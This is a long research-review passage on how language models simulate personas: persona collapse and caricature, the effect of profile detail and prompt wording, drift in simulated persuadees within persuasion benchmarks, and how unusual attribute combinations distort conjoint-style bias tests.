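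In political simulations, a few words are enough to produce a caricature. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies into personas and asked the personas how they felt about each party. With the full personas, GPT-4o mini exaggerated the gap between feelings towards the two parties by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona described Democrats in similar terms.

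Removing statements such as "You hate Donald Trump" eliminated the 15-point exaggeration. The judgements of character softened only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. Adding that the persona loved or hated soccer did not change political polarisation. The findings were similar with three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

Some of the exaggeration came from the personas themselves. Respondents had rated politicians and groups from 0 to 100, and the program turned any rating of 10 or below into "You hate" and any rating of 90 or above into "You love". Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model may also exaggerate because it treats each line of a persona as an instruction, even though a survey records a position on every issue, including those a person hardly thinks about. Their sample persona is a strong Democrat who considers herself only slightly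 liberal. Her moderation appears in one sentence among several partisan ones, and a model could easily fail to reflect it.

### Measuring the shape of a simulated population

Xiao and colleagues studied persona collapse by treating each persona's answers to a 44-question personality test as a point in 44-dimensional space. They used three measures to compare 1,144 personas per model with 2,058 real Americans.

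Coverage shows how much of the human range the personas reach. Each real person gets a neighbourhood, which extends as far as their k-th nearest real neighbour:

coverage = neighbourhoods containing at least one persona / all neighbourhoods.

The Hopkins statistic shows whether the personas form clumps. A program picks random points in the region that the personas occupy and measures the distance from each point to the nearest persona. It also measures the distance from a random sample of personas to their own nearest neighbours:

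Hopkins = distances from random points / (distances from random points + distances between personas).

If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and the result is near 0.5. If they form tight clusters, each persona has a close neighbour but most random points are far from any persona, so the result approaches 1. A regular grid gives a result closer to 0.

Local intrinsic dimension shows in how many independent ways people differ from those most like them. It depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a line, doubling the distance takes in twice as many neighbours, and on a flat surface four times as many. In d dimensions, it takes in 2^d times as many. The program estimates d from a point's k nearest neighbours:

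local dimension = −1 / average of log(distance to a nearer neighbour / distance to the k-th neighbour).

A population can do well on one measure and badly on another, as these results show. The last two columns measure how well the personas express the personality traits assigned to them:

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimension | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
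| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B's personas cover most of the human range but vary in only half as many ways as people do. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers trained further on literary characters, gave the neutral answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her looks the most varied, but almost none of its personas resemble real people. Adding personas does not solve the problem. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 1,100, coverage and local dimension rose only slowly.

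Fidelity is the rank correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on the test. For every model with a fidelity above 0.9, the high and low groups' scores differed by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues call this polarisation, because differences between human groups are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations and psychologists consider a difference of 2 huge.

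That comparison is not quite fair, because the human figures are for groups that happen to differ somewhat in personality, while the personas were assigned to be high or low on the trait. If a trait is normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds of real people differ by about 4.1 within-group standard deviations, and the top and bottom tenths by about 8.5. A gap of seven or eight is therefore exaggerated if "high" means the top third, but not if it means the top tenth. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is exaggerated under either definition.

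The comparison with Americans has a similar problem, because Xiao and colleagues' personas came from several countries and included deliberately unusual people, so they had no reason to match an American sample exactly. Xiao and colleagues expect a comparison with a worldwide sample to show an even larger shortfall, but some personas who look unrealistic next to Americans might resemble people elsewhere. A separate plot provides better evidence of collapse. When Qwen3-32B was given the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, its answers still formed clusters. Most of the eight models were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

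Models that exaggerate personality can also erase differences between personas in moral judgement. On 17 of 131 moral dilemmas, all of Qwen3-4B's personas gave the same rating. One possible reason is that the questions in a personality test nearly repeat the persona's profile, while moral dilemmas are less direct and require the model to apply the profile.

### Does a more detailed persona help?

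If models fall back on group labels, more detail might make personas more individual. Two studies reach opposite conclusions.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that adding attributes makes personas more alike. The personas began with age and gender, then gained education, decision style and background one at a time. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas fell from 14.4 to 5.9 over these stages, with most of the drop coming when education was added. The distance did not fall steadily when descriptions of the same attributes were lengthened from 12 to 2,050 tokens (word fragments), so length was not the cause.

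In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that richer profiles make personas more distinct and more realistic. They took five model-written profiles, made a shortened version of each, and had DeepSeek-V3 take a personality test 300 times with each version. They then tested whether a clustering program could group the results by persona. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 with the short profiles and 0.98 with the full ones. Most of the improvement came from one pair of personas that had been nearly indistinguishable with the short profiles.

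These findings are partly compatible, because they concern different distances. Suppose two short profiles produce average results 10 units apart, and repeated tests of each scatter by 5 units. If fuller profiles reduce the gap between averages to 6 units and the scatter to 2, the personas are closer together but easier to tell apart. In Bai and colleagues' data, the scatter fell with all five profiles, but the averages moved further apart in four of the five pairs, so the findings still partly disagree.

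Bai and colleagues treat steadier answers as an improvement, while Suchecki and Florès count it as a failure when a profile determines the answers too completely. People don't answer a personality test identically every time, and without a figure for how much their answers vary, there is no way to know how much steadiness is too much in a simulated person.

Each study also compared its personas with human behaviour, but changed more than the amount of detail. Bai and colleagues compared how five personality traits vary with age in simulated and real populations:

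| Personas | Distance from the human curves |
|---|---|
| Standard model-written profiles | 70.25 |
| Same profiles, with an instruction to answer honestly | 63.45 |
| Profiles written like characters in a novel | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters from Wikidata | 23.75 |

The last step added detail, but it also replaced the people with characters that human authors had invented. DeepSeek may have known many of these characters from its training data. The curves are also averages, so a population could match them perfectly even if everyone of the same age gave the same answers.

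In the other study, personas with only age and gender were 70% accurate at predicting whether marketing emails would succeed, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles. For brands' social media posts, the figures were about 62% and 53%. But the detailed profiles described each brand's ideal customers, while the simple ones represented the wider public. A broad group may predict a public reaction better than a narrow one, regardless of how detailed the personas are.

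*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* also reports that groups who disagree more strongly in reality were often no further apart in simulation. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. However, the test included only pairs of groups chosen because they disagreed strongly, and leaving out milder disagreements can weaken a correlation. On one task, two versions of one Llama model have the same correlation to four decimal places, which suggests an error.

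Further studies suggest that the kind of detail matters more than the amount. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models' answers with Americans' answers to the World Values Survey in more than 70,000 cases. Giving the models personas with several attributes did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy changed little on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. An average over all respondents can hide such losses, which is a concern for work on unusual personas.

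*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing attributes that correlate with the answer in existing survey data. This simple method worked better than asking a model which attributes mattered. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) similarly concludes that personas are useful when they contain evidence of how people from the right population behave, not just more text.

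Even so, text that adds no information can change the results. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 turn four attributes into a short first-person profile, then answer a survey from that profile. The average error fell from 6.1 to 4.5 when the model gave a probability for each option, and from 11.4 to 9.6 when it had to choose options. The correlation between simulated and real differences among demographic groups rose from 0.54 to 0.78 with probabilities, but fell slightly with choices, from 0.39 to 0.36. A researcher could therefore conclude that richer profiles make group differences more accurate or less accurate, depending on the answer format.

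### How much depends on the wording?

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, kept the identity constant and varied how the prompt expressed it. They combined three ways of assigning a role with three ways of describing the person:

| Assigning the role | Describing the person |
|---|---|
| "You are…" | A name, such as Ms. Garcia |
| "Think of…" | A phrase, such as "a Hispanic woman" |
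| Questions and answers in an interview | Labelled categories, such as "a person of gender 'female'" |

Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender, and answered survey questions for eight of those combinations. Prompts that used names or an interview format led to fewer words typical of a group, such as "heritage" and "resilience", and usually to more varied texts. When the prompt told Gemma 3 27B to think of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, 69.5% of the self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none in the interview format.

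A model may use fewer group-specific words because it is stereotyping less or because it has ignored the group. The survey results help distinguish between these explanations because real groups differ in their opinions. With OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the interview format brought answers closer to real ones when the prompt stated race and gender, reducing the average distance from about 0.14 to 0.12. When the prompt used names instead, the distance stayed at 0.14, so names may have removed some real differences along with the stereotypes. Models can also misread names, as when a surname common among Black Americans produced a history enthusiast from Paris.

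Larger models were no better at representing disagreement within a group. Llama 3.3 70B usually identified the group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. A liberal who disagrees with most liberals would almost never appear in such a simulation unless her profile stated the disagreement.

For unusual personas, the interview format is more promising than using a surname, which wouldn't convey a view on the defence budget. The accountant's prompt could include interview questions about her politics and military spending, with her answers. Lutz and colleagues varied only race and gender, so it is still untested whether this would help a model preserve two clashing opinions.

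## What happens to tests of persuasion?

A persuasion test measures a change in opinion, which protects it from some of the errors described so far. If a model makes every liberal ten points too liberal both before and after an argument, subtracting one rating from the other removes the error. But an odd persona can still distort the score if the model gives it the wrong starting opinion, makes it too easy or too hard to convince, or makes it more stereotypical as the conversation continues. No published study appears to have tested these effects by varying how plausible the personas are. The claim that odd personas can distort persuasion scores is therefore an inference from studies that each cover only part of the process.

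### How the test produces a score

Most tests with a simulated persuadee follow the same steps:

1. The researcher describes the persuadee in a prompt. The description can be a full profile or very little. A prompt in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) gives only a topic and the strength of the person's belief, from 0 to 100.
2. The persuadee rates a claim, such as "The country should spend more on its military."
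3. The target model argues for or against the claim, usually over several turns.
4. The persuadee rates the claim again.

Moore calculates the score as

score = (rating after − rating before) × s,

where s is 1 if the target model argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. If our liberal accountant starts at 85 out of 100 and ends at 55 after hearing arguments against military spending, the score is (55 − 85) × (−1) = 30. In Moore's experiments, the starting rating also determines what the target model argues. It supports the claim if the persuadee starts at 50 or below and opposes it otherwise.

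### Where an odd persona can distort the score

The table shows four invented conversations with the accountant, whose profile says that she strongly supports military spending:

| What goes wrong | Before | The target model argues for | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | Less spending | 77 | 8 |
| She starts with the typical liberal opinion | 35 | More spending | 65 | 30 |
| She gives in too easily | 85 | Less spending | 55 | 30 |
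| She drifts towards the stereotype | 85 | Less spending | 55 | 30 |

All three faults produce the same score. In the second row, the target model argues for the wrong side and gets credit for moving the persona back towards the opinion in her profile.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are poor at guessing what a person thinks before reading an argument. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then gave their opinions again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each participant from demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

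When the models had to supply the starting opinions, all six produced too few strong ones, and their final opinions were also systematically wrong. When the prompt included each participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no detectable bias. They still missed each participant's final opinion by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Pohl and colleagues also found that removing the demographic and personality details from three models' prompts had no consistent effect on accuracy.

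A wrong starting position matters even more in tests that adjust for how far the persona could still move. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes a test that divides the change in position by the largest change possible in that direction. On its five-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 scores 1, while a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.25.

Stating the accountant's opinion in the prompt, the obvious remedy, does not help with the other two faults, because the opinion then conflicts with her politics throughout the conversation.

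Simulated persuadees often give in to arguments that should not convince anyone. Moore tested a persuader that only repeated a sentence saying the proposition was true or false. Ordinary simulated persuadees changed their views more in response to this than to GPT-5. One persuadee's agreement with government censorship of the internet barely changed after a conversation with GPT-5, but rose from 3% to 92% after the persuadee heard the repeated sentence.

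Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found that simulated people also gave way readily in conversations with each other. They first asked each simulated person for an opinion and how open they were to changing it, then paired people with matching or opposing opinions. Opponents rarely ended in outright disagreement, even when their prompts specified which side to take. Most of their conversations ended near neutral.

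It is hard to predict how an incongruous opinion would change this. A model might treat the accountant's view on defence as weakly held because the rest of her profile suggests the opposite view. Or it might treat the view as her defining trait and defend it against every argument, as in a caricature. Real liberals who want a larger army could hold that view weakly or firmly, and only data on how they respond to arguments could show which is more common.

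A simulated person's opinion can also change when nobody is arguing against it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), simulated partisans gradually moved towards the position the model took when it wasn't assigned a party, even when they talked only with members of their own party.

A persona can drift towards the model's default opinion, which may differ from the stereotype of the persona's group. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican personas shifted more than Democratic ones, which suggests that the default is closer to the Democratic side. For a liberal who wants more military spending, a left-leaning default and the liberal stereotype would both lower her rating, so a drop would not show which one caused it. A conservative who wants less spending would make a better test, because the stereotype would raise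 his rating while the default would keep it low.

### The neutral-conversation control

Researchers can measure drift by giving the same persona a conversation with no persuasion in it. Suppose that the accountant falls from 85 to 55 after the target model argues against military spending. In a second run, she spends the same number of turns discussing gardening and falls from 85 to 63. She lost 22 points without hearing a single argument, so the persuader can account for only 8 of the 30:

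effect of persuasion = 30 − 22 = 8.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about who is easy to persuade. Here is the same invented accountant next to a conservative with the same opinion on defence:

| Persona who wants more military spending | Fall after persuasion | Fall after gardening | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Conservative | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The liberal seems two and a half times as easy to persuade as the conservative without the control, but she is slightly harder to persuade once the control is added.

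Comparisons between target models are less fragile, but they can still mislead. If the rating falls by 25 points with a second target model, and drift accounts for 22 of them, that model's real effect is 3 points. The two models stay in the same order, but their scores of 30 and 25 look close even though the first model was almost three times as effective. Drift would work against a target model that argued for *more* spending. If its arguments raised the rating by 8 points while drift lowered it by 22, the test would record a fall of 14 points, and the model would appear to have failed.

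Subtracting the control result makes the estimate noisier, because the control result is uncertain too. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, an estimated effect of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 16 with 50 conversations of each kind, and about 4 to 12 with 200 of each.

The subtraction also assumes that the accountant drifts equally in both conversations. She might drift less when arguing about defence, because each time she defends her view, the model has another statement of it to read. Or she might drift more, because the word "liberal" in her profile is more relevant to politics than to roses.

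A conversation about defence in which the target model takes no side would be a closer match, but it might still change opinions. Real people can change their minds when they discuss a subject even if nobody argues for a side, so some of the change in a simulated persuadee could be realistic. It would help to use both controls, with the gardening conversation measuring drift and the even-handed discussion measuring the effect of talking about the subject at all. Real people may show little drift. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment on voice conversations with language models in which the opinions of participants who had no conversation were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measurements.

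Moore used an off-topic control in which human participants rated a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid" but discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Persuasive conversations shifted people's ratings significantly more than off-topic ones, although the reported totals leave only nine conversations for the control group. For simulated persuadees, Moore's main checks were the persuader that only repeated the claim and a comparison of arguments for and against the same claim.

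That second comparison suggests how drift could affect a score. One simulated persuadee began almost certain that felons should not regain the right to vote, but after hearing arguments in favour, it ended at 93% agreement that they should. When it began at 99% agreement and heard arguments against, it stayed at 99%. Drift towards the model's default opinion would produce this pattern, but so would stronger arguments in favour.

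*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives more direct evidence that personas can bias a measured effect. Its simulated users had persona labels that were irrelevant to the choice they faced, and their prompts explicitly asked for neutrality. The labels still shifted their choices and distorted estimates of treatment effects, even though the users correctly reported that they were neutral. A persuasion score is an estimate of a treatment effect, so it could be distorted in the same way. However, the study tested only irrelevant labels, not clashing attributes.

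Drift is harder to suppress than to measure. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) used personas with ADHD to test five ways of reminding models of their persona during conversations. All five slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The most effective, an instruction aimed at the specific behaviour that was fading, reduced the later rate of decline by 87%.

In a persuasion test, such reminders would interfere with the measurement. Repeating that the accountant supports military spending would counteract the target model's arguments. Repeating only the rest of her profile would emphasize that she is liberal, which could make the drift worse.

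Moore's alternative persuadee avoids part of this problem by storing beliefs outside the conversation. A program keeps a probability for the main claim and for several related beliefs. After each message, a language model identifies the arguments, the program adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that matches them. Bare repetition moved this persuadee less than GPT-5 did, and its results depended least on which side the persuader argued. In principle, the program would change the accountant's opinion only in response to an argument, so the opinion could not fade between arguments. Moore did not give these persuadees demographic profiles, so it is unknown whether the approach would protect an incongruous opinion.

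### Why persuasion tests disagree

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks included changing someone's opinion on a social issue, persuading someone to eat less meat, talking someone into giving money to a con artist, and getting someone to say a secret word without noticing. No test involved human persuadees. One of the nine gave unstable results, so the main analysis used the other eight.

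The tests ranked the models very differently. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The table shows the average rank correlation between tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All eight reliable tests | 0.25 |
| The same tests, leaving out refused or empty attempts | 0.34 |
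| Five tests of rational persuasion with one another | 0.56 |
| Three tests of manipulation with one another | 0.03 |
| All eight tests, on the ten smaller models | 0.35 |
| All eight tests, on the five frontier models | 0.00 |

Dementaviciute and colleagues split the items in each of the eight tests in half and got similar rankings from both halves, so random error explains little of this. They found two likely causes.

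The study scored a refusal as zero, so a model that refused to manipulate anyone looked incapable of it. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the secret-word game. Some models refused indirectly. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it in 64% of its texts. But when it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

The other likely cause is the type of task. Tests of rational persuasion mostly ranked the more capable models higher, so they also tended to agree with one another. Tests of manipulation did neither. This pattern is tentative because there were only eight tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping them, and the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

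The study did not establish persona plausibility as a cause and was not designed to detect it. It used GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee in every test that needed one, and it did not compare plausible personas with implausible ones. Using a single persuadee made sense for the study's purpose, because in three of the original tests each model had played its own persuadee, so its score depended on how easily it gave in as well as on how well it argued. With implausible personas, the score would also have depended on how the model portrayed them.

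One of their checks suggests that the choice of persona can matter. The test about eating less meat has two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. The 15 models were ranked separately on each persona, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.30. With only 15 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that the best persuaders of one persona were the worst persuaders of the other. But it gives no sign that a model's rank with one persona predicts its rank with the other. Each ranking used only 40 conversations per model, so noise may explain part of the mismatch.

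Changing the model that played the persuadee mattered less in their study. When a Claude model replaced GPT-4.1 mini in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Moore found a larger effect from changing how the persuadee worked. The persuader that only repeated the claim ranked first of six against one ordinary simulated persuadee and second against another, ahead of most or all of the frontier models, but it ranked last against the persuadee with stored beliefs.

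### Do simulated persuadees change their minds as people do?

The best-known problems with simulated persuadees would matter less if their reactions still matched those of real people. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

*Ψ-Bench* supports the use of simulated persuadees. In its human study, five people wrote descriptions of themselves and then debated a set of topics with one fixed persuader model. A language model also played each person, based on the description, in conversations with the same persuader. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the resulting conversations on nine-point scales:

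| Rating | Human persuadees | Simulated persuadees | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation | 7.85 | 7.50 | 0.50 |
| How well the persuader adapted to the person | 4.81 | 4.47 | 0.48 |
| Effect on the person | 4.94 | 4.77 | 0.45 |

The averages are close, but the study included only 50 conversations. The correlations may also be partly due to the topics, since an opinion that is easy to change in a person may also be easy to change in a simulation. More importantly, the benchmark uses simulated persuadees to rank ten target models, but the study tested only one persuader, so it can't show whether people would rank the models in the same order.

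It also provides little evidence about implausible personas, because all five profiles described real people and so none could be impossible. For the benchmark's own profiles, DeepSeek-V3.2 reconstructed each debate persona from a Reddit user's activity and writing style. For the other tasks, the model adjusted existing personas to fit the request, which may have removed some unusual combinations. *Ψ-Bench* does not pair every persona with every request, and leaves comparing different personas on the same request to future work.

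Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models read the posts and replies, took the role of the poster, and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

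Agreement with the real posters was barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5.5 was wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also differed greatly in how often they accepted a reply. By design, half of the replies had persuaded the real posters. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. A target model that used the same arguments on both would therefore look far more persuasive with Gemini as the persuadee.

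The wording of the role mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more resistant, and Gemini's rate of acceptance fell from about 80% to about 20%. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people, while replies that stayed close to the original post's wording were more likely to persuade models.

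Some of the disagreement may come from the data. A poster who changed their mind only after further discussion would count as unpersuaded by the first reply, and the forum records a partial change of mind as a complete one. Chen and colleagues also gave the models no information about the posters beyond their posts. A good persona might have improved the results, though Pohl and colleagues found no consistent benefit from demographics and personality traits.

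The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. *Ψ-Bench* compared average ratings of whole conversations, while Chen and colleagues checked individual decisions. A simulation can get the average right and still be wrong about most individuals. Pohl and colleagues found this pattern within a single study. GPT-5 mini had the smallest average error of their six models, at 0.01 points, but missed individual opinions by 0.82 points. The average error was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

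The averages do not always match either. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), simulated voters changed their opinions more than human voters did, although the overall trends were similar. Pohl and colleagues found that models changed their opinions more often than people, but by smaller amounts.

Matching the human average is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate for unusual personas. If 5% of the personas in a test are incongruous and their scores are 22 points too high, the overall average rises by only 1.1 points. A researcher comparing that average with a human one would probably not notice the error. Only a separate comparison for unusual people would show it, and none of these studies made one.

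### What deliberately plausible personas leave untested

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only personas that make sense. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, used 18 personas with 11 attributes each, including age, profession, income, politics, religion and country of origin. Roy checked that each combination was plausible and consistent, for example that a persona's politics suited their profession and country of origin. The personas were also moderate, and their profiles included no opinions on the experiment's topics.

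Nine models played these personas as both persuaders and persuadees. The topics came from tweets about the war in Ukraine, many of them propaganda. Roy measured a persuadee's belief with five differently worded questions, before and after it read a persuasive paragraph, and calculated how far the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer had shifted.

This design was reasonable for Roy's purpose, which was partly to test whether personas more easily persuade others like themselves. Six of the personas had almost nothing in common, six shared about half of their attributes, and six were nearly identical. Adding odd combinations would have made it harder to tell whether similarity explained a difference in persuasion.

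But the consistency check removed the personas that could reveal an effect of implausibility. If a persona's politics must suit its profession and country, few personas can go against expectations. The profiles also state no opinions, because Roy wanted the model to infer each persona's position from the profile as a whole. If the model inferred a stereotype, nothing in the profile would contradict it, so the error would stay hidden.

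Roy's results therefore apply to plausible, moderate personas and can't be assumed to extend to unusual ones. Adding matched pairs of personas, like those in the proposed test for silent repair, would show whether unusual ones react differently. Each pair would have one usual and one unusual persona with the same stated opinion on the topic. Each persona would read either the persuasive paragraph or one of equal length about gardening. If the unusual personas shifted more than the usual ones after both paragraphs, the extra movement would be drift. If they shifted more only after the persuasive paragraph, the model would be making them easier to persuade, and researchers would need to find out whether real people with those attributes are also easier to persuade.

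## What happens to tests of bias?

The usual test of bias changes one attribute of a person and keeps the rest the same. A researcher might describe a 41-year-old female accountant to a model, ask what salary she should request, and then repeat the question for a man with the same age, job and experience. If the model consistently suggests a lower salary for the woman, sex must be the reason, because nothing else in the prompt has changed.

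In some of these tests, the target model advises a user described by the attributes. In others, it plays that person, and the researcher checks whether it makes more mistakes or different decisions when playing a member of one group. In both cases the target model reads the description, unlike in CompanionSafe, so an odd combination of attributes can affect its answers directly.

Changing one attribute of a persona while holding the rest fixed can also change how common the persona is. Very few American construction labourers are women, so changing a labourer's sex from male to female turns a common profile into a rare one, and the model may react to the rarity as well as to the sex. Changing the accountant's age from 41 to 5 creates a profile that no real person has. The model's answers would certainly differ, but the difference would not show discrimination against real accountants, since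 none of them are five years old.

### Separating the group from the surprise

Suppose a model scores loan applicants out of 100. It takes 2 points off for being a woman and 5 points off for anyone whose sex is unusual for their job. These numbers are invented:

| Applicant | Man | Woman | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labourer | 70 | 63 | −7 |
| Nurse | 65 | 68 | +3 |

A researcher who tested only labourers would find a bias against women more than three times its true size, and one who tested only nurses would find a bias against men. Averaging the two gaps gives the true gap of −2 points, and half the difference between them gives the 5-point penalty for being unusual. Both calculations are correct only if an unusual man loses as many points as an unusual woman.

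The same numbers could also come from a stereotype, if the model associates female labourers and male nurses with unreliability but does not penalise unusual people in general. To test this, the researcher could add an unusual detail that has little to do with sex, such as keeping bees. If beekeepers also lose about 5 points, the model probably penalises unusual people in general.

Under either explanation, a real woman who works in construction would be worse off, because she would get the lower score. But the two explanations call for different remedies, and neither justifies saying that the model takes 7 points off for women in general.

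None of the model studies described below measured a penalty of this kind, so its size is unknown. Research on people suggests that the format of a test can change an attribute's effect. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that a short list of attributes makes people pay more attention to each one than they would in real life, which exaggerates its effect. They also argue that a striking attribute can change how much weight people give to the others, and can reverse an effect. Their experiments support one prediction of this theory, that an attribute's effect shrinks or reverses as the list gets longer. They did not study implausible profiles or language models, but their argument may be relevant to a four-line persona because it is a very short list.

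### What a conjoint experiment averages

Fu and Li examined conjoint experiments, surveys in which people rate or choose between profiles with randomised attributes. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) asked American adults to act as immigration officials. Each adult saw five pairs of invented immigrants and chose one from each pair. The immigrants varied in nine attributes, including education, profession, country of origin and reason for applying.

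Hainmueller and colleagues summarise the influence of an attribute with the average marginal component effect. For the effect of education, for example, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Choose one combination of all the other attributes, including those of the competing immigrant.
2. Find how often people would choose the immigrant with a college degree and how often they would choose the same immigrant with no formal education, then subtract.
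3. Do the same for every other combination.
4. Average the differences, giving each combination its assigned weight.

In symbols, for a change from value a to value b,

effect = Σ p(v) × [Y(b, v) − Y(a, v)],

where v is a combination of the other attributes, Y is the share of people who would choose the profile, and p(v) is the weight of that combination. Nobody has to test every combination. In a second experiment, on presidential candidates, 311 people rated 3,466 profiles out of a possible 186,624. Because a program had drawn each attribute independently, simply comparing the average results for two values of an attribute gave an unbiased estimate of the effect.

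The weights are part of how the effect is defined, so two researchers who choose different weights can report different effects from the same answers. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason to prefer others. They also warn that a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate an effect.

The immigration experiment excluded some implausible profiles in advance. Only immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia could be described as fleeing persecution, and doctors, research scientists, computer programmers and financial analysts had to have been to college. This spared respondents from judging a doctor who had never gone to school. But it also meant that the estimated effect of having no formal education applies only to the remaining jobs, such as janitor or waiter, because there were no uneducated doctors to compare with educated ones. As an alternative,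 Hainmueller and colleagues suggest keeping implausible combinations and giving them less weight.

A bias test with similar exclusions has the same limit. If a researcher removes all female construction labourers as implausible, the test can no longer show how the model treats them.

### Common and rare profiles

Suppose a model rates women 2 points below identical men in common profiles and 12 points below them in rare ones. Half of the profiles in the test are rare, but only 10% of people have such profiles:

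| Weighting | Common profiles | Rare profiles | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid | 50% | 50% | 7 |
| As in the population | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| Rare profiles removed | 100% | 0% | 2 |

All three averages are correct, but they measure different things. People face an average gap of 3 points, so reporting 7 would make it look more than twice as large. Reporting only the 3-point average would hide the 12-point gap that one person in ten faces. A safety report should therefore give the gap for each kind of profile alongside any average.

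Most conjoint experiments in political science make every value of each attribute equally likely. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed five years of these experiments in political science journals and found that 88% of the articles did this. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the distribution they used.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people chose between political candidates with 13 attributes. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with only three of 296 actual Republican legislators. A filter for impossible people would not have corrected this, since some Republicans do support abortion rights. De la Cuesta and colleagues argue that removing extreme profiles is not enough in conjoint experiments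 generally.

They estimated what would happen if the candidates had the attributes of actual members of Congress. The table shows how much being a woman changed a candidate's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

| Candidates' other attributes | All candidates | Candidates for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | −1.25 | −0.09 |
| As among Republicans in Congress | −2.20 | −1.98 |
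| As among Democrats in Congress | +2.64 | +5.69 |

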